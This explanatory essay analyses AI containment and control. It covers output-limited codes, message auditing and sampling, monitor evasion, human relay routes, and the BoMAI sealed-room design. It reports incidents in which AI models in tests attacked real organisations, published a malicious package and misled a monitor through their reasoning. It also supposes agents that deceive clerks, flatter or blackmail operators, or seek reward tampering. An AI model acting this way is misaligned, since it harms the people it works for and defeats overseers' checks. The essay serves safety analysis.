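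*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms the reasoning about incentives by mapping what affects the oracle's reward. The actual world doesn't affect that reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the actual world. But this argument assumes that the AI pursues only the reward its designers intended. A badly trained model might pursue something else or write a harmful answer by accident. So, unlike a correctly vetted list, the counterfactual oracle doesn't guarantee containment.

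### Four codes for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company replaces the agent's free text with four codes. Every working day at nine, the mediator sends the clerk one code about the oldest invoice in the queue:

- The invoice matches an order.
- The invoice does not match an order.
- The supplier has reported a change of details.
- The agent has nothing to report.

The agent can no longer send the false message about new bank details. It can send the third code, but this only prompts the clerk to make her usual call to the supplier. It can't give her an account number, plant a new telephone number in her file or tell her that a factory will stop at noon.

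The remaining risk depends on how she responds to each code. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is forged or wrong, and she pays whenever the code is "matches". A sender picking codes at random would choose "matches" a quarter of the time, so she would pay a bad invoice in 0.25% of cases. The bound for two bits is four times that, or 1%. The AI can reach this bound by sending "matches" for every bad invoice. In that case, the company should expect to pay two bad invoices out of every 200 it receives.

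She could compare every invoice with its order herself, whatever the code. The agent could then do little harm, but it would save her little work. The codes are useful only to the extent that they change what she does, and a dishonest agent can exploit those changes. A reasonable compromise might be to use the codes only to decide which invoices she checks first, since a false code would then delay a payment but not approve it.

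At two bits a day, the agent chooses 400 bits over 200 working days. If the engineers treat the year as one long message, the bound is worthless, because $2^{400}$ is more than $10^{120}$. If they can show that a random code leads to a fraudulent payment at most one time in a million, whatever happened before, the bound for the year is $200 \times 4 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.08%. The clerk is unlikely to decode a secret message from 200 codes, but after calling suppliers about a hundred false changes of details, she may skip the next call on a day when a fraudster's letter with a new account number is on her desk.

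She also needs to see the invoices. If the agent could choose which of 1,000 stored documents to show her, it would gain about ten bits of output and could pick the one forged letter among them. So the mediator has to pass on documents in order of arrival, without input from the agent.

With only four codes, the agent can no longer explain why an invoice doesn't match or negotiate a delivery date with a supplier. The company bought the agent to handle correspondence, so for most of that work the company would have to hire someone to write the letters or go back to free text and add other safeguards, such as having someone review each message before it goes out.

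## Can auditing the AI's messages restore a guarantee?

The purchasing company could go back to free text and have a person or program audit the agent's messages. The auditor can review every message before delivery, inspect a log afterwards, or read a random sample. Review before delivery can stop a harmful message from reaching the clerk, while later review can only detect harm or deter people who know that someone may check.

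### Before delivery, afterwards, or a sample

The software proof can easily cover review before delivery. The mediator holds each message until the auditor approves it, and the engineers can prove that no message reaches the clerk without approval, whatever the agent writes. This is an ordinary containment guarantee, but it doesn't establish that the auditor was right to approve the message.

A log helps only if someone reads it in time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An auditor who read the log at the end of the day would have been too late to prevent those downloads.

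The company can give the auditor time to act by delaying the effect of the AI's messages. If the bank holds every payment to a newly changed account for five days and the auditor reads the log daily, she can cancel a fraudulent payment after the clerk has ordered it. Inspecting the log then prevents the loss, though not the false message.

If the clerk knows that an auditor will compare her payments with the telephone records, she has a good reason to make the calls. Some AI systems may also behave better when they expect an audit, but a containment guarantee can't rely on deterrence, because it also has to cover an AI that ignores the consequences of getting caught.

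Sampling is cheap, but it easily misses rare events. If the auditor reads each message with probability $f$, and $k$ of the messages are harmful, the chance that she reads at least one harmful message is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. If a random 1% sample, or 1,410 runs, had contained no break-ins, Anthropic could have said with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 of the 141,006 runs contained one.

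Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often the purchasing agent misquotes invoice numbers, but a poor defence against a single false message about bank details.

### The officer at the guard

Armed forces have long used people to review messages leaving classified computer systems. A guard is a device that passes messages between networks with different levels of secrecy. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes the ACCAT Guard, which connected a highly classified system to a less classified one. The Guard let messages pass freely to the more classified system, but it showed each message going the other way to a Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to release it.

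The officer could certify only that he saw nothing in the text on his screen that was too secret for the other system, not that the message was true or that its readers would act on it sensibly. He might also release a harmless-looking detail without knowing that a reader could combine it with another to work out a secret.

He also did not protect people on the secret side from persuasion. If someone on the less classified system wrote a convincing lie to an officer on the other side, the Guard let it through without review. The purchasing agent's false message to the clerk is more like that lie than like a leaked secret, so the Guard is a better precedent for stopping leaks than for stopping manipulation.

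Human review also complicated the proof about the software. The Guard ran on KSOS, an operating-system kernel that let information flow only upwards. To send approved messages down, the designers needed trusted processes, which are programs with permission to break the kernel's rule. Someone then had to verify these programs as well as the kernel. Rushby quotes a report that this work took far more resources than planned. He also complains that existing formal models did not specify what to prove about a kernel and its trusted processes together.

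Later guards automated the decision. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) described one that applied filters chosen by each site. A filter could check the sender's and recipients' addresses, the types of attached files, a digital signature, or a line of text giving the message's classification. These checks were fast, and checking a signature raised the average delivery time only from 35 seconds to 44.

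The formal analysis showed that the guard reclassified a message if and only if the site's filters accepted it. According to Smith, the purpose was to ensure the tests always ran, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be". The analysis did not cover software outside the guard's trusted core, and the guard relied on walls, protected cables and access controls to keep data from bypassing it. Moon and Varshney's proof relies on effect exclusivity for the same purpose.

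The filters also depended on honest senders. Whoever wrote a message had to add its classification line, and Smith wanted sites to choose filters that made it likely an authorised person had knowingly decided to release the information. If the purchasing agent writes both the message and its label, the label adds no independent evidence. A signature could show that the agent sent the message, which the company already knew.

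People still make the decisions that such filters can't. ATO Pathways' *CCI 000033*, a copy of a security requirement, calls for human review when a system cannot make an information-flow decision itself. For the purpose of protecting secrets, American rules for accrediting classified systems have placed all intended users who received a system's output without reliable human review inside the system's boundary. By that definition, the clerk is inside the purchasing system's boundary unless someone reliable reviews the messages it sends her before she gets them.

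### What happens after a catch

Suppose the auditor catches 99% of harmful messages, and that this holds for every harmful message the agent could write, not just for an average one. If the agent can keep trying after each catch, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the first catch ends the run, the agent needs its first attempt to pass, which happens 1% of the time. Further attempts don't increase this chance, because the agent can make them only after the first one has passed.

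| Harmful messages the agent tries to send | Chance at least one passes if the agent may continue | Chance if the first catch ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

The company can gain more by stopping the agent after a catch than by finding a slightly better auditor. If the agent could continue after being caught, an auditor who caught 99.9% of harmful messages would still miss at least one out of 100 about 9.5% of the time.

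False alarms make this rule hard to follow. If the auditor also wrongly rejects 1% of honest messages, she has about an 87% chance of rejecting at least one of the 200 honest messages the agent sends in a year. The company would then shut down an honest agent in most years. In practice, the company would investigate each rejection and restart the agent if it found an innocent explanation. But an agent that can write a misleading message may also give a misleading explanation of it, and every mistaken restart gives the agent another chance to mislead.

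The rule also has to cover copies of the agent. If 1,000 companies use the same dishonest model and each stops its own agent after the first catch, a harmful message should get through at about ten of them. To prevent this, the first company to catch its agent would have to warn the others, and they would have to switch off their agents before the next attempt.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action that no explicit permission covers. When it denies one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the system asks the user. Anthropic later ran this classifier on the transcripts of three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in one involving Opus 4.7 and 7% in one involving an internal research model.

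When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with the classifier in place, the model often tried similar actions after a denial, and the classifier blocked those too. Anthropic therefore expects auto mode would have stopped this attack. It is less confident about the internal model. If each action had an independent 66% chance of denial, the next three actions would all be denied about 29% of the time. With a 7% chance, this would happen about once in 2,900 tries, so the user might not hear of the problem for a very long time.

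The same classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic thinks it did so much worse on the internal model's run because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. A company can't safely use a catch rate from one setting in a guarantee for another.

A stricter auditor would have caught all three attacks. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flagged each run within the first 7,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words), probably because the opening instructions described an attack exercise. But Anthropic doesn't use either kind of classifier in such tests, because they flag too much of the work the tests require.

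### A second reviewer

The company might hire a second auditor and release a message only if both approve it. If each misses 1% of harmful messages independently, both miss the same one only once in 10,000 times. But their errors are probably not independent. If $m$ is the first auditor's miss rate and $c$ is the chance that the second misses a message that the first has missed, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=mc.$$

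| Chance the second auditor misses what the first missed | Chance a harmful message passes both | Chance at least one of 100 passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% |

Two accountants who have taken the same course and read the same file are likely to accept the same forged letter, especially if the second can see that the first approved it. If the agent can find a kind of message that both auditors reliably miss, it can send only that kind, and the second auditor adds no protection.

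An AI's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the program that audits it. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor used another Claude model, Opus 4.8, with a second filter to check its results. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and when the monitor could read that reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

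This test shows how an auditor can adopt an error from the AI it audits, though it didn't measure the correlation between two independent auditors. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the internal model's run, the monitor probably caught the attack only because the model had identified the harm and described it in its reasoning.

Running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without might therefore catch more than running the same version twice. Similarly, a second auditor would help the purchasing company more if she worked from different evidence than the first. One could read the agent's messages while the other compared bank accounts with records that the agent can't change.

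### The auditor is another recipient

A human auditor has to read a manipulative message before she can reject it. This makes her another recipient, and the agent can tailor the message to her instead of the clerk. It might persuade her to approve the message, or to do something else within her power. Anyone the company hired to audit her decisions would have to read the messages too.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, after a closer look, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and blamed the mistake on wanting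 to disclose the incidents quickly. Nobody has shown that Claude was trying to influence Anthropic's investigators, but its account affected their first conclusions.

The company doesn't need an endless series of auditors, because it can give the auditor fewer powers than the clerk. She can release or refuse messages, but she can't make payments, edit the register or give the clerk instructions. If the agent completely wins her over, the worst she can do through the system is approve everything or hold up honest messages. Approving everything would expose the clerk to the same messages as before the company hired the auditor.

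However, if the clerk knows that an auditor has already checked a message about new bank details, she may feel less need to call the supplier. An audit that catches some bad messages could then make the remaining ones more dangerous. The company would have to measure the clerk's error rate again with the auditor in place, or keep requiring her to call every time.

Replacing the human auditor with a language model means one fewer person reads the message, but it adds the model's own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe a circular dependency, in which an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model judging it in the same way. Restricting what the judge reads and decides can help. But Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on material unlike their training data, so these models may suit narrow, structured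 decisions better than free text.

A simpler program is easier to verify. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts data before it enters a network. Some control information has to bypass the encryption, and the software that sends it is too complex to verify. A small program called a censor therefore checks that everything on the bypass looks like legitimate control traffic. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could reduce the room for illicit messages to an acceptable level.

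The engineers could also verify a censor that passes only fixed forms, such as the four codes, but the company would then have to give up much of the free text it wanted the auditor to judge.

### Harm that no single message contains

An auditor who judges one message at a time can approve every step of a fraud. In the fraud that begins with a false telephone number, she would probably approve both the message giving the number and the later one about the bank account, since suppliers often change numbers and banks. An auditor who remembers the first message might notice the connection, but only if she also knows that nobody independently confirmed the number.

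The messages may come from different agents. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they used a message board that connected separate runs. Raftari points out that runs that are each limited on their own can develop a shared memory and coordinate in ways that an analysis of any single run would miss. If the purchasing company ran a separate agent for each supplier, its auditor would need to read all the agents' messages together.

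Reading more messages doesn't help when they lack the information needed to judge them. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had nearly the same name as a real one. A reader had to know which systems belonged to the exercise to recognise the attack as unauthorised. Anthropic also suggests that its monitor had trouble with the internal model's run because the transcript alone gave little sign that anyone had been harmed.

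The purchasing auditor likewise can't tell from a message whether a new account number is genuine. She can phone the supplier, which may well prevent the fraud, but she is then repeating the clerk's check. Some messages can also carry hidden content that no auditor, human or automated, could detect.

### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic's review of its own tests depended on knowing which transcripts to read. The company began the review on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and reports that it had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The review was fast, but it began after the models had already broken in. Anthropic said that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped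 to reveal the problem sooner.

The review had also missed an incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found an overlooked batch of transcripts in August, while compiling material for METR's independent investigation. It included a January run in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search for the relevant transcripts, which missed the batch.

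Raftari concludes that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". He wants organisations that report a clean result to show that their transcripts are complete, that nobody has altered the logs, and that the search can find the kind of harm it is meant to detect. The chance that an audit finds a harmful run is the product of three probabilities: that the run is in the collection, that the search selects it, and that the reviewer recognises the harm. If each is 90%, the audit finds the run about 73% of the time.

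Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July review, but it doesn't establish that there were no other serious incidents. The search found all four known cases, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 53% of such cases. That figure assumes the four were typical of what the search had to find, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Claude was also reviewing transcripts of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their errors. METR's investigation could help because its staff can read transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

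Like a containment proof, such an audit assumes that people know every route the AI can use to send messages. Anthropic first looked for runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which runs had access, and the search missed transcripts from other runs that also had it. If the purchasing agent has a route to the clerk that its engineers don't know about, the mediator can't hold those messages for review, and they may never appear in the auditor's log.

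## Can restricting who receives the messages restore a guarantee?

If the agent can write to fewer people, an auditor has less to read, and the company can choose recipients with little power to do harm. The company's mediator already restricts the agent to an allowlist of thirteen addresses. The clerk is the dangerous recipient because she makes the payments. Suppose the company removes her and leaves only the twelve suppliers.

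The engineers can prove the new rule as easily as the old one, so the company can now claim that the agent never sends the clerk anything.

### The supplier who telephones the clerk

The agent tells a supplier that the company has approved a £15,000 advance on its next order, and that the supplier should phone the clerk to arrange it. The supplier believes this and calls her. The clerk calls back on the number already on file, hears the same request, and finds the supplier's account on the register. She pays, although nobody at the company approved an advance.

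She followed her contract, which requires her to check who is asking and where the money will go, but not whether the company owes it. An honest supplier will probably return the money if it still has it.

To see what went wrong, draw a point for each person and an arrow from one person to another whenever the first can contact the second. Let $A$ be the allowlist, and let $R(A)$ contain everyone on it and everyone whom a chain of arrows can reach from there. Let $P_v$ be the set of effects that person $v$ can bring about. If the engineers assume nothing about how people behave, the guarantee covers human-mediated effects only if

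$$P_v \cap X = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } v \in R(A).$$

The mediator controls only the arrows that leave the agent. Removing the clerk from $A$ leaves her in $R(A)$ as long as one supplier has her telephone number. For an ordinary company, $R(A)$ includes almost everyone with a telephone.

A longer route is still less likely to work on any one attempt. Suppose a direct message has a 10% chance of getting the clerk to make a bad payment. If a supplier passes the request on 30% of the time, and she is as likely to believe the supplier as the agent, the indirect route works only 3% of the time. But the agent has twelve suppliers to try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

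$$1-(1-0.03)^{12} \approx 31\%.$$

They probably aren't independent, since the clerk should become suspicious when a third supplier asks about an advance. But she may trust a supplier she has known for years more than an email from a program.

An allowlist is still useful. It would have stopped the agent in AISI's tests from writing to a maintainer who had never dealt with it. The company can also use data-flow policies like CaMeL's to limit what the agent tells each supplier, though these don't control what the supplier repeats. But the list alone can't protect the company's money. A rule that the bank pays only on a manager's signed order would have stopped the advance, because it reduces the clerk's powers no matter who writes to her.

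A list of approved recipients would be enough only if someone also kept those recipients from affecting anyone or anything else. The company can't stop its suppliers from communicating with others, but a laboratory could choose a single recipient and isolate that person.

### One operator in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a reinforcement learner that can write to only one operator, who sits in a sealed room with the computer. It is "myopic" because it tries to maximise its reward only for the current session, or episode. They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

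At each step of an episode, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If he presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives zero for every remaining step. If he doesn't press it, a time limit ends the episode. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

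In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses BoMAI's messages so that it can learn from what he does. BoMAI is more likely to call on him when it expects to learn more, but that probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The 2019 paper includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box, and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams that pass through the glass, so he can't touch the computer. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues think that a nation or a large company could afford the room, and that the operator's job would still be much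 safer than a coal miner's.

They also consider less likely leaks. An operator could in theory signal by moving around, because his body blocks neutrinos (particles that pass through almost everything) slightly better than air does, but a person blocks only about one neutrino every few years. The hardest problem is sound travelling through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They suggest cancelling most of the sound and masking the rest with noise, but leave the detailed engineering of the support unsolved.

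If the room works, its containment guarantee covers the operator as well as the AI. Whatever the AI writes or the operator does while the door is closed, the two of them can't send more than a chosen number of bits to the outside world. The engineers don't have to assume that the operator is careful or honest, but they do have to make some assumptions about physics, including that he can't start a nuclear reaction with only his body and his clothes.

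This guarantee is possible because the room takes away almost all of the operator's powers. Once he leaves, he gets them back and the guarantee no longer covers what he does. An early version of the design also had an "amnesia antechamber", which the later proof doesn't need. An operator who forgot everything on his way out couldn't carry a harmful idea out with him, but he would also forget the answer he came for.

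### Why changing the outside world earns no reward

Once the door opens, the safety argument relies on BoMAI's incentives:

1. BoMAI chooses its messages to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then the episode is over, and the operator has given all of its rewards.
4. BoMAI therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising by changing the outside world.

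An ordinary reinforcement learner with long-term goals has no such limit. If it could seize control of whatever supplies its reward and keep people from interfering, it could give itself the maximum reward for as long as it ran. Cohen and colleagues regard seizing control in this way as the correct behaviour for a system that maximises reward, however carefully its designers specified the task. They call BoMAI "unambitious" because power outside the room is of no use to it.

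The counterfactual oracle also removes an incentive, by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. BoMAI's operator, however, reads its answers, and his reaction determines the reward. BoMAI's design therefore removes its incentive to affect the outside world but not its incentive to influence the operator while he is in the room.

The four steps also have a gap, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody can change later. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that eventually alters the stored number. Whether this plan looks worthwhile depends on whether BoMAI takes its reward to be the number the operator types or the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two have always been equal, so BoMAI cannot learn from past data which one is its reward.

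Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't establish that an agent will behave well. The agent acts on its own model of the world, so they also had to show that BoMAI would settle on a model without this loophole.

### A prior that charges for memory

BoMAI learns by comparing a huge number of world-models, which are programs that predict what the operator will type. It gives each program a prior weight, then raises or lowers that weight according to how well the program predicts. At the start of each episode, it picks the program with the most weight and plans as if that program were correct.

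Cohen and colleagues designed the prior to favour programs that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Each program has two phases. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory, so it can work out everything that happened outside while the door was shut. During an episode it has only a fixed number of memory cells, and the prior penalises it for each one. If $\mathrm{Space}(\nu)$ is the memory that program $\nu$ can use during an episode, its prior weight is

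$$w(\nu) \propto c(\nu)\,\beta^{\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}, \qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $c(\nu)$ depends on how many internal states the program has. With $\beta$ at one half, ten extra cells divide the weight by about a thousand. With $\beta$ at one tenth, they divide it by ten billion.

A true model of the sealed room can ignore the outside world during an episode, because nothing outside can affect the room until the door opens. A model in which the reward depends on later tampering should need more memory, because before it outputs the reward, it has to trace a message's consequences out of the room, through the operator's later actions and back to the computer's memory.

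The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its reward corresponds to something real that doesn't depend on how the current episode's messages change the outside world.

### The eventual benignity theorem

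Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the world-model that BoMAI plans with in episode $i$. The theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\left[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for every } i>i_0\right] = 1.$$

With a severe enough memory penalty, the designers can make the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models as close to one as they like.

In the proof, the model BoMAI plans with eventually becomes very accurate about what happens when BoMAI acts as it does. With a severe enough penalty, that model also very probably uses no more memory than the true model. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than that. So the model BoMAI plans with must be benign.

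The theorem requires that the true world-model is among the programs BoMAI considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. It doesn't give a value for $i_0$. A severe penalty may even delay the result, because it favours models too small to be accurate, and BoMAI then needs more experience to discard them.

The theorem guarantees that, in the limit, BoMAI plans its messages using a model in which changing the outside world brings it no reward. It doesn't rule out effects on the outside world or lies to the operator. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". They put the operator in the room because some tasks, such as judging a research proposal, need a person to decide the reward. They would leave the operator out for a task that a program can score.

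### Does a larger world need more memory?

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. In September 2019 they took the programs on its public leaderboard that used neural networks and scored above the median. For each task they chose the program with the smallest network. They measured a task's size by how many numbers describe its state, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

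| Task | Numbers describing the state | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally had wider networks. But the networks for the two bipedal walkers differ by a factor of four even though their states are the same size, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. The programmers were also competing for high scores and had little reason to find the smallest network that would work.

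This is weak support for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. They mainly wanted to show that the assumption is testable. A better test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it, since a model of the room and the outside world contains a model of the room. They found no existing data for such a comparison.

Even a strong trend in such data would not be enough, because the theorem requires every accurate model that isn't benign to use more memory than the true one. One small exception could break the proof. The exception wouldn't have to involve tampering with the computer, because a model also counts as not benign if its rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the real world.

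### Removing an incentive and preventing an effect

Suppose the purchasing company puts its clerk in the room with BoMAI. She describes a doubtful invoice, BoMAI advises her, and she rewards the advice according to how sensible it seems. Then she leaves and decides whether to pay. BoMAI recommends payment because a clear, confident explanation for paying earns 0.9, while admitting that it can't tell whether the invoice is genuine would earn 0.7. If she pays and the invoice is a forgery, the company loses its money.

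BoMAI gave this advice because doing so earned more reward, and it would have given the same advice if the invoice had been genuine. The payment was a side effect. A containment guarantee would have to rule out the payment no matter what BoMAI wrote. The theorem rules out only one incentive BoMAI might have had to cause it.

Removing that reason helps a good deal, because the objection to relying on the clerk's contract was that a capable AI could search for messages that lead her to cause harm. In the limit, BoMAI has no reason to search for messages that move money, gain it allies or get it copied to another computer, so any such effect would be accidental.

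BoMAI still searches for messages that raise the clerk's ratings, and these may be more harmful than ordinary messages. If confident advice earns high ratings and also leads people to skip checks, BoMAI will produce a lot of it.

The theorem applies only to one algorithm, BoMAI, unlike the proof about the purchasing agent's software. If someone replaces BoMAI with a system that plans beyond the end of the episode, the sealed room still blocks messages while the door is closed, but the theorem no longer covers what happens after it opens.

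One participant in an online discussion of BoMAI asked whether the agent needs a working box or only has to believe that it is in one. A false belief might remove the incentive just as well, but it would not stop information from leaving the room, and the agent might discover that the belief was false.

### Answers that please the operator

That discussion took place in the comments on Cohen's 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Some of the comments concern a prior that he later replaced, but the ones about the operator also apply to the published design.

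Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, objected to the word "benign" because an AI with this property would still hack the operator's mind, if it could, to get the maximum reward. Cohen paid him $20 for the objection and later changed the post's claim from "benign" to "unambitious", which he said was what he had formally shown. The published theorem still calls the world-models benign, in its own narrow sense.

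Dai also found a case where the room makes the advice worse. If the operator describes symptoms that need emergency treatment and asks whether he should go to the hospital, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because his leaving would end the episode and its rewards. Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in claiming that BoMAI would do whatever task people wanted. The operator has to be able to decide the reward without leaving the room, so the task is really to give an answer that sounds plausible to him.

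Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, won $20 for a related complaint that the system gives answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are actually good. He argued that anyone who relied on it in a complicated world would soon fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. But they argue that deceiving the operator is not a dangerous failure, so people can keep adjusting the system until it works. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team of operators, now better informed, can ask for another. In the next episode, they can ask for the best argument against the new proposal.

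This reply is more persuasive for research than for purchasing. A laboratory can test a proposed cancer drug before giving it to patients, and it learns something when the drug fails. The clerk may not learn that BoMAI's advice was wrong until a fraudster has emptied the account. Cohen and colleagues are right that deception is a smaller danger than an AI that takes over the world, but the company bought its guarantee to prevent fraud. Cohen reports that he and Dai never quite agreed in the forum discussion that such tinkering would be safe.

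The 2021 paper also describes two variants that might make BoMAI more honest. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers, and the operator decides which has won. Each agent has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator states the probability $c$ he now assigns to some future event, and BoMAI scores $\log c$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't.

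The purchasing company might ask the clerk how likely a supplier's new account is to be genuine. If BoMAI's message leaves her 99% sure and the account is false, BoMAI's score is about −4.6. If the message leaves her undecided, the score is about −0.7, so BoMAI has a reason not to mislead her. This works only for questions that someone eventually settles, and it rewards BoMAI only for her accuracy on the question asked, not on anything else the message led her to believe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally for both variants but do not prove that either produces true answers.

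### Blackmail and what the operator carries out

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than deception. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" gives two reasons why a threat from BoMAI to its operator wouldn't be extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after he leaves, "knowingly or unknowingly". He can defeat any threat by doing nothing, so BoMAI could hardly make a credible one. Second, even if BoMAI wanted to frighten him, global catastrophe would probably not be the most believable threat.

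The reply is strongest when the operator knows he has received a threat. He can then leave, tell his colleagues and discard everything BoMAI wrote. An unknowing agent doesn't know which of his actions to avoid. He also can't ignore everything BoMAI writes, because people use it to get answers they can act on. The company could prevent all harm from the clerk's sessions by forbidding her to act on the advice, but BoMAI would then be useless to the company.

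The operator may also leave with something less specific than a plan. Dai worried that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a worldview that made him generous with rewards, and that the operator might later want to spread it. Dai feared that bad but extremely persuasive ideas could do lasting damage as they passed from person to person, though he didn't expect the operator to seize power.

Cohen thought it unlikely that something so extreme would happen without the AI aiming for it, and the theorem gives this some support because it removes BoMAI's reason to aim for it. But the more that ideas which persuade someone in the room also tend to spread outside it, the less reassuring this is, and an idea that makes one person enthusiastic may well be one he repeats. Opening the door restores every arrow from the operator that the sealed room had removed from the contact graph.

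### Before the limit

The theorem allows BoMAI to behave dangerously for any finite number of episodes, and one could be enough to cause serious harm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have only informal arguments about this period. They mainly argue that BoMAI should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, particularly if the mentor demonstrates this. Because it never observes the outside world directly, it should take much longer to learn enough about that world to make elaborate plans. By the time it could form a dangerous plan, it would already know that the plan would earn no reward.

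This is plausible for a system that starts out knowing nothing. But a language model that has read much of the internet knows a great deal about the outside world before its first episode, so it could learn the two lessons in the opposite order.

A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, apparently Christiano, argued that a limit theorem of this kind was easier to prove and less valuable than Cohen supposed. The commenter reasoned that a model loses weight whenever it wrongly predicts a high reward for tampering with the computer and BoMAI acts on the prediction. This can happen only finitely often, so the agent would become harmless in the limit even if it had learned by trying dangerous plans. Cohen replied that he had looked for a proof that didn't depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. In his proof, the bad models are outweighed because of the prior, so BoMAI doesn't have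 to test them.

The commenter wasn't convinced that penalising memory-based models was enough, because many similar loopholes could cause trouble before the limit. Dai won Cohen's largest prize, $120, for identifying one of them. The worry is roughly that a short program might simulate a whole universe with intelligent beings, who could predict accurately for a while and then give false predictions for their own purposes. These exchanges were about the older proof. Cohen considers the new prior much better, but the published theorem still covers only the limit.

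He also suggested letting the mentor control a fixed number of episodes at the start. That would give BoMAI time to discard some of the bad models, but he admitted that it wouldn't guarantee safety starting with the first episode BoMAI controlled. He thought the remaining risk would come from a confused agent, as with a self-driving car, and he couldn't think of a plausible dangerous example.

### An algorithm that nobody can run

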